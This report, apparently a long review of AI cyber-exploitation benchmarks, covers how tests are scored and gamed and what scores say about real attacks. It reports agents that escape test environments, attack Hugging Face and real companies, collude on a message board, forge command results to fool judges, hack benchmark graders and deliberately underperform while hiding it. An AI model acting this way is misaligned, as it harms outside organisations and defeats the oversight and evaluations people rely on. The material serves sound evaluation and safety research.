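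The other two routes used old kernel flaws. A kernel old enough to contain the planted flaw also contains others that its developers had not yet fixed, and one of those may be much easier to exploit. In one task, the intended exploit required careful control of the kernel's memory, but a model used a simpler flaw in the same kernel. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the kernel version and chose a different published flaw, even though a ready-made exploit for the intended one was in a folder it could read. Both models showed skill, but their successes would have been scored as exploits of the intended flaw. The ready-made exploit also threatened the task's validity, because an agent could have run it without understanding it.

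The researchers disabled password logins, replaced the key, removed the unneeded kernel feature from one task and removed a permission from the container in the other. They also read the transcripts of successful escapes to check that each agent had taken the intended route. Reading transcripts can reveal only the routes that agents have already used, so a stronger model may still find another unintended one.

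### Flags and successes in *ExploitGym*

In *ExploitGym*, Wang and colleagues count only an exploit of the given flaw as a success. Closing every other route to the flag is impractical when the targets are hundreds of versions of real software, so they also report how many flags each model captured by any route.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the given flaw | Flags captured another way |
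|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

More than a third of all captured flags came by another route. Mythos Preview has 31% more valid successes than GPT-5.5 but only 8% more captured flags, so the choice of measure also changes how the models compare.

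Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found two patterns. Usually, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for others by reading the source code or, in a few cases, feeding the program random inputs.

*ExploitGym* tests whether an agent can exploit a given flaw, so a flag captured through a different flaw is not a valid result. A maintainer who wants to know whether a reported crash is dangerous learns nothing from an agent that got in another way. It is also harder to compare models if one works on the given flaw while another looks for an easier target.

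An attacker, however, can use any flaw that works. Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out is arguably harder than exploiting one that comes with a description and a triggering input, and Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags an important sign of capability. If those flags are counted, GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 is larger than its successes alone would indicate. Its successes roughly doubled, while the flags it captured in other ways rose from 11 to 90.

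Those 90 flags do not amount to 90 discoveries, because an agent may already know of flaws in an old version of a program. *ExploitGym* also does not count a run as a success if the agent reproduced a published exploit. Many of the program tasks share a project with others, so one easy flaw might yield several flags. The gap shows that strong agents often find another way in, but it does not show how often they discover something new.

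### Judging which flaw the agent used

A flag doesn't show how the agent got it, so Wang and colleagues use two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each running as an agent. The judges receive the transcript, the exploit files, the triggering input and the description of the flaw, and a person decides if they disagree.

To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag. They excluded one because neither could tell which flaw the agent had used. The agent used the intended flaw in 30 of the remaining 58 runs and did not in the other 28. GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels on all 58 runs, and Opus 4.6's matched on 56.

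This agreement is impressive, but 58 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Both times Opus 4.6 made a mistake, it accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. This matters for Mythos Preview because Claude was the only judge of the runs Anthropic carried out. If Claude wrongly accepts 2 in every 28 unrelated exploits, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count. The estimate is rough, but an error of that size would not change the ranking.

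The two judges agreed on 294 of the 313 flags they both assessed. The other 19 were split fairly evenly between cases where only GPT-5.5 identified the intended flaw and cases where only Claude did, so neither judge was much more lenient than the other.

The automatic checkers in *ExploitBench* don't rely on a model's judgement, and anyone who repeats a check should get the same result. A model judge may misinterpret a long transcript, or text written by the agent may sway its verdict. But a checker that tests only for code execution can't identify the flaw that allowed it.

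A tester could partly automate the check for whether an exploit depends on the given flaw by running it against the patched program, as *CyberGym* does with triggering inputs. If the exploit still works, it does not depend on that flaw. Failure is weaker evidence that it does, because the patched version may arrange its memory differently and break an exploit that never used the flaw. A tester who cares which flaw was used will therefore probably still need to exercise some judgement.

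### Faults in the test itself

Automatic checkers can also be flawed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score without doing the work. BenchJack analyzes how a benchmark grades runs, lists the weaknesses, then builds a cheat and runs it through the official grading procedure. The cheat may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

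BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its cheats achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, nine lines of code made the tests report a pass regardless of what the agent had written. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, the agent could access the correct answers.

The researchers sorted the flaws into eight classes, several of which could easily affect an exploit task. The agent and the checker may share a machine, the answer may be stored where the agent can read it, or the checker may rely on a report from software that the agent can alter. The researchers wrote a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers.

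Many of the faults were repairable. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. After three rounds, BenchJack could find no hackable tasks in WebArena or in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

The ten benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work, so the audit does not give an error rate for exploit tasks. Finding a possible cheat also doesn't show that any model has used it, though some models have used cheats. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

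Exploit tasks have an additional problem because the skill they test can also be used to attack the test. A model that gets better at exploitation is more likely to find a gap in the harness or the checker, so a fault that did no harm with last year's models may distort this year's scores. Programming benchmarks are less prone to this, since a model can become a much better programmer without getting better at fooling them.

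### Solutions the model may already know

A model can also capture a flag because it saw the solution in training. Even if the checker is perfect and the agent uses the intended flaw, the score then reflects memory more than reasoning. Whether the result is valid depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that remembers old exploits helps attackers who target outdated software, so these successes should count in a test of the danger to such software, but not in a test of how the model would handle a new flaw.

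Marchand and colleagues chose flaws with published exploits because, they argue, a fixed set of known flaws allows controlled comparisons, whereas the set of unknown flaws keeps changing. Most tasks in *ExploitGym* have no published solution, so agents have less to memorise, but the maximum achievable score is unknown.

One remedy is to keep tasks private, as AISI does with some of its container escapes, but outsiders then can't inspect the tasks for faults like those BenchJack found. Private tasks can also leak. In the July 2026 incident described below, agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

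Another remedy is to use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. These are scarce and stop being new once developers train the next model. A tester who replaces them each time can't easily tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the new flaws.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on *ExploitGym* and other cyber evaluations left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material related to their tasks. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses in public products because it wanted to measure their full ability. It has since deactivated the research model, tightened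 the isolation of its test environments and restricted their internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

Unexploitable flaws complicate the calculation of a success rate, and they also give a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to score. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 *ExploitGym* tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared what they had learned even though they should have been working separately.

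Two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a shorter account, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

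Within hours, the agents had worked out how *ExploitGym* generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without exploiting anything. They kept going because they had read the *ExploitGym* paper and expected a judge to check how they got the flag. OpenAI said in its first statement that the models entered Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

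### What happened to the scores

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI says that its internal version checked only the flag, not how the agents obtained it, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their score.

The attack was unnecessary only in the sense that the agents already had flags that would have passed, which does not make the scores more useful. According to OpenAI's technical report, the evaluation is meant to measure whether a model can find and exploit the vulnerability itself, rather than get the answer some other way. A flag that an agent generated from the benchmark's public code does not show whether it can do this.

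Some of the affected runs may also have understated what an agent could do. Agents recruited others to deliberately end their own runs and submit an answer to see how the scorer reacted, so a zero from such a run is not evidence that the agent lacked the skill. Other agents with identical tasks worked on them together, so even a genuine exploit might be the work of a team. These attempts also violate pass@k's assumption that attempts are independent.

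OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most of them never used the message board. Those agents' results may be sound, but a tester would have to examine the runs to tell them from the others, since the scores look the same.

The missing route check may also explain why OpenAI's June score for GPT-5.5 was almost twice the number of successes that Wang and colleagues had counted. The score was equivalent to 233 tasks, much closer to their count of 210 flags. If OpenAI was counting flags in June, most of the apparent improvement came from a looser definition of success. A later switch to the stricter definition would help explain why GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower in November than GPT-5.5 had in June. This is an inference, because OpenAI's account of the scorer is about the July runs.

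The incident also shows a weakness of judges that rely on transcripts. Wijk and colleagues analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that about 7% contained false command results, which agents had produced by running one command and making it look as if they had run another. All the examples they saw were small and easy to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with this finding. Either way, a judge should not assume that a transcript is accurate when the agent has a motive to deceive.

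The scores became less informative, but the agents' conduct revealed abilities that the test did not score. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in working systems, rather than starting from a flaw they had been given. They combined these flaws with exposed passwords and other credentials, and divided the work among themselves over several days.

That is strong evidence that the agents could do these things at least once, but it can't replace a test score. Nobody set a fixed task or budget, and hundreds of agents contributed, so we can't calculate a meaningful success rate for a single agent. The investigators also had limited time and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. How often agents behave this way also depends on the conditions. OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions from its public products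 could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym* runs.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were working on capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

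In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, then found a real company with the same name and attacked it instead. These runs can't show whether the model could have solved the intended task. They also provide less evidence about exploitation skill than the OpenAI incident does, because the Claude models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and did not exploit any complex flaws.

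In a fuller review of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and no others of similar severity. The harm to the organisations was real, but only seven runs were affected, so the effect on average scores would have been tiny. Average scores are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of failure.

Anthropic also changed its explanation after the fuller review. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. The models' reasoning had made this explanation look more convincing than it was. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

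Anthropic has since built a capture-the-flag task that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The right response is to stop and report the problem, so an agent that captures the flag has failed. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

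## From test scores to exploitation of real systems

An agent that captures a flag without cheating has still only beaten a target that a tester chose, under conditions the tester set. A company that makes a browser or a database wants to know whether an attacker with the same model could break into its product. A test score helps answer this only if the test is still hard enough to measure the model's ability and resembles a real attack.

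### How quickly tests fill up

*Cybench* became too easy for the best models within two years, and they came close to the maximum score on SandboxEscapeBench within months. Scores on OpenAI's puzzle tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company has since retired its internal puzzles and *CVE-Bench* as saturated. Two of the four public benchmarks it now uses were saturated almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on *ExploitBench* even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. On SRE-Bench, where an agent must work out how a compiled program behaves without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks given four attempts at each.

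Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports a harsher view from David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a security company that sells AI-driven attack testing. Slater says his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless". The team reached that verdict before *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* existed, and most models still did badly on both in May 2026.

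Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark described below, notes that saturated tests can still compare smaller models and show when a new model has lost a skill. They are much worse at ranking the leading models. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on *CyberGym*, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On *ExploitBench*, GLM-5.3 scored below both.

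The *CyberGym* lead may mean very little. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's flaws are described too vaguely to identify. The best models can already crash the target in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. Differences among the top scores may therefore reflect how well models guess which crash the checker accepts.

Models may also be closer to the maximum possible score on *ExploitGym* than their results suggest. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of its flaws probably allow code execution with the defences off. If the true share is 65%, the maximum is about 584 of the 898 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes would then be 27% of that maximum, and GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% would be about three-quarters of it.

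A perfect score can also overstate what a model did. OpenAI gives full credit for an *ExploitBench* flaw if any of five attempts achieves code execution. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then achieved code execution with a different old V8 flaw that it recalled. Astra's 100% score therefore doesn't prove that all 41 flaws are exploitable. OpenAI says exposure to old flaws may have inflated the results.

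### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics accused the company of exaggeration. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

Epoch AI found that people comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were often using different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Scores on many of the tests available at the time were also close to the maximum, so even the April version could beat GPT-5.5 by only a few points on them.

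To get a clearer comparison, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. This kind of index jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can place models on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks. Epoch AI also lowered the maximum score for *CyberGym* and *ExploitGym* to allow for tasks that no model could solve.

The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on newer tests, including *ExploitBench*, *ExploitGym* and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

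The intervals overlap, so the index alone is modest evidence of a gap. The individual exploit benchmarks strengthen that evidence. But combining tests can't make up for something they all lack, and the index mixes scores from single attempts with scores from eight or more attempts.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence about its ability. OpenAI's default filters block overt requests for exploits, so most customers never had access to the skill that the benchmarks measured.

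### Exploits from recent patches

Anthropic has also tested AI models on a task closer to an attacker's daily work, turning a newly published patch into an exploit before everyone has updated. Attackers used to take long enough that many system owners could update first. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

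Six Claude models each received 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with builds from before and after each fix. They did not have the developers' tests for the flaws or internet access. With three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview produced inputs that triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, and turned eight of those into exploits that ran code. Its first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and two other models produced one each.

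The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that became public after the models' training data ended. As in KEX-bench, the models had no Windows source code, so they worked from compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of the code. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the flaws and used eight to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

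No other model completed a Windows exploit. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. It could read and write kernel memory and had found the randomised addresses, but it could not combine these primitives. KEX-bench does not test whether a model can combine them.

The table compares Mythos Preview's results on the patches with its benchmark scores from a few weeks earlier.

| Test | Target | Main information supplied | Attempts per flaw | Flaws exploited |
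|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitBench* | V8, with its sandbox on | Patch and source code | 3 | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Firefox patches | JavaScript engine alone | Patch and compiled builds | 3 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| *ExploitGym*, kernel tasks | Linux kernel, main defences off | Triggering input and source code | 1 | 12 of 193 (6%) |
| Windows patches | Windows kernel | Patched and unpatched compiled code | 3 | 8 of 21 (38%) |

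*ExploitBench* would have predicted the Firefox result well. The two tests have a similar design and produced similar results, but the exact match is luck, since with only 18 flaws the 95% interval is 25% to 66%.

The *ExploitGym* kernel score would have made the model look much less dangerous than it proved to be on Windows. The Windows task should have been harder, because the agent lacked source code and faced the kernel's defences, but the agent also had the patch and three attempts instead of one. The choice of flaws probably mattered too. Microsoft had already classed all 21 as ways to gain higher privileges, whereas many of the kernel flaws in *ExploitGym* came from automated crash reports and may not be exploitable.

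Expert predictions about individual flaws were also poor. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

For the Firefox patches, the median delay between the public fix and the release that contained it was 19 days, while Mythos Preview needed hours to write an exploit. Xiao and colleagues ran the tests after the fixed versions were out, so they infer from the timings that an attacker could have had an exploit before users could get the fix. They conclude that a lone operator with no special expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The timings support the claim about speed better than the one about expertise, because Anthropic's researchers had built and refined the harness. The browser's outer sandbox was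 also missing, as it was in the Firefox 147 test.

These results came from a restricted model, but similar skills may not stay restricted for long. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If exploit development follows the same pattern, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI's estimate covers cyber tasks in general, so the delay for kernel and browser exploits could be longer.

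### Finding flaws outside a benchmark

The patch tests give the agent the location of the flaw. Evidence about how well agents find unknown flaws comes mainly from companies that have used the models on their own software, and it is harder to interpret.

Epoch AI counted serious published flaws in software from 21 organisations. In April 2026, when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, the count was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite human researchers. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

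The clearest contrary case is curl, a data-transfer library whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and flagged four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

One library isn't enough evidence to answer the question, particularly if those tools had already removed most of the findable flaws. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The two skills are connected because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real.

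### FrontierCyber: real systems under fixed conditions

Discoveries in live software are convincing, but they are a poor basis for comparing agents because results depend on which software someone chose, when they looked and how much they spent. Irregular designed FrontierCyber to use real software while holding these conditions constant. Its targets include phones, routers, databases and media-processing services, with their normal defences where the test setup allows. Most targets have no planted flaw, and the agent is not told where to look.

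Every challenge has a fixed environment, objective and starting position. On a physical phone, for example, the agent might start with control of an app with no special permissions and have to obtain a file from the owner's downloads folder. It can use any method, and a hidden flag confirms success.

Irregular also places markers to detect partial progress. In one type of phone challenge, it installs an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to list the phone's apps. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got information across a boundary, even if it never completes the task.

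Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the quality of the code and the strength of its defences, sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and corrects its predictions after seeing how models perform. Failure on one challenge is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, so Irregular judges ability by the pattern of results across the whole suite.

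According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so by exploiting previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results are stronger evidence about real systems than a score on old flaws, but the test can't be repeated in the same way for long. When a model finds an unknown flaw, Irregular reports it to the maintainers. The flaw then becomes public, and a later model may know about it. Irregular therefore compares models only if they are run on the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time. It would not compare a June run with a September run even if the software were identical.

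OpenAI has built a smaller test of unknown flaws, Sandbox Bench, around the kinds of software that help confine its own agents. The 22 challenges cover programs that run untrusted code, programs that read complex files, and proxies that control what can leave a network. All but one use flaws unknown to the maintainers. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra succeeded against four of the five programs that run code but only five of the 14 that read files. OpenAI also surrounds such programs with containers and hardened virtual machines, so an escape in the test would not have freed an agent from its real environment.

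### Attack ranges

Most FrontierCyber tasks require one security outcome on one system. An attack range, by contrast, is a simulated network where an agent must link many steps, such as breaking into one machine, finding passwords there and using them to reach another.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended company network. Epoch AI notes that it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model at the time had failed all ten.

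AISI built its harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy, the hardest, has no planted route, so the Astra models that solved it must have found their own. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off.

Ranges measure the later stages of an attack, which a single exploit task leaves out. They are also easier to repeat than tests on current software, since the tester owns the whole network and can keep it unchanged. But they are less realistic, because a simulated company has no real staff or years of accumulated exceptions and forgotten machines, all of which could make an intrusion harder or easier.

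All-or-nothing results on a single range, like those on Zero Energy, also can't show how far apart Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are, or how much harder a network Astra could handle. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which has ten long scenarios, gives a finer measurement. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on it, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the tests leave out

Sceptics have good reasons to treat an exploit score as an overestimate of the threat. An attacker has to choose a victim, find out what software it runs, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and then profit from the access. A flaw may also be harmless if the victim never uses the faulty feature or outsiders can't send data to it. Most exploit tasks remove all these problems before the agent starts.

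Stealth is probably the largest omission. The crashes in the container tasks are one sign of how easy agents can be to detect. Irregular lists alarms and monitoring only as a possible addition to FrontierCyber. Models have done worse when it has tested evasion separately. On Irregular's short "atomic" challenges, Astra averaged 100% in exploitation and simulated network attacks but 52% in evasion, according to OpenAI.

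Tests restrict the agent in ways that an attacker would not. *ExploitGym* normally gives one agent two hours and one attempt. A criminal group can run many agents for days, keep whatever works and abandon difficult targets. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

People can also do the parts of an attack that a model does badly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering exploits and avoiding detection all take time, but argue that exploit development was the step most limited by scarce expertise. A group that already knows how to break into companies may need only the exploit, and for that group the steps missing from a test hardly weaken the inference from a high score to real attacks. Those steps matter much more for a beginner who depends on the model for the whole attack. The Zero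 Energy results suggest that even a beginner might now complete much of an attack, at least where nobody is monitoring the system closely.

Low scores are also weak evidence of low ability, because a model can fail on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hides its ability in ordinary tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour.

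### How scores feed into OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies have to act on this evidence before anyone knows how well it predicts real attacks. OpenAI's highest cyber rating, Critical, applies to a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also applies to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

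OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical, because it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. When it released Astra on 3 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, making Astra its first model to reach that level.

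No benchmark score could have settled the question, because *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* use known flaws, while the definition requires unknown ones in hardened systems. OpenAI's account of the cyber benchmarks also gives no pass mark, though the same document gives numerical thresholds for many of the biology tests.

The most relevant evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents and search the web, and the experts were not allowed to suggest ideas. Within 29 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12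 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating-system kernel and use one to gain higher privileges.

These results seem at odds with Irregular's, which included no success against a fully hardened target. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. OpenAI does not name the products it tested, to protect their users, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the targets were. The two successes described in detail may not count as "many" systems. Even so, a cautious company would be right to choose the higher rating, because a mistaken Critical rating would cause some delay and extra security work, while a mistaken High rating could put the ability to attack hardened systems into general use with weaker protection.

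OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the security-trained version of Astra, on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Astra was already rated Critical, so the new rating does not by itself indicate a further jump in capability.

The model is nevertheless very good at exploiting known flaws. It reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 in the same harness. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. But the general-purpose Astra solved more FrontierCyber challenges than it did, according to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*. Training for security work seems to have helped more with known flaws than with the open-ended attacks that the Critical definition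 describes.

The two models have the same rating but very different customers. OpenAI released Astra widely, with training and filters meant to block harmful requests. GPT-6 Cyber is for work that general models tend to refuse. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of fears of misuse. Because the rating describes what a model could do, OpenAI also has to consider which requests each released version will carry out.

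It also has to consider what a model might do without being asked, especially after the July 2026 incident. In a test without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-6 Cyber attacked services outside its assigned scope 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 0% for Astra.
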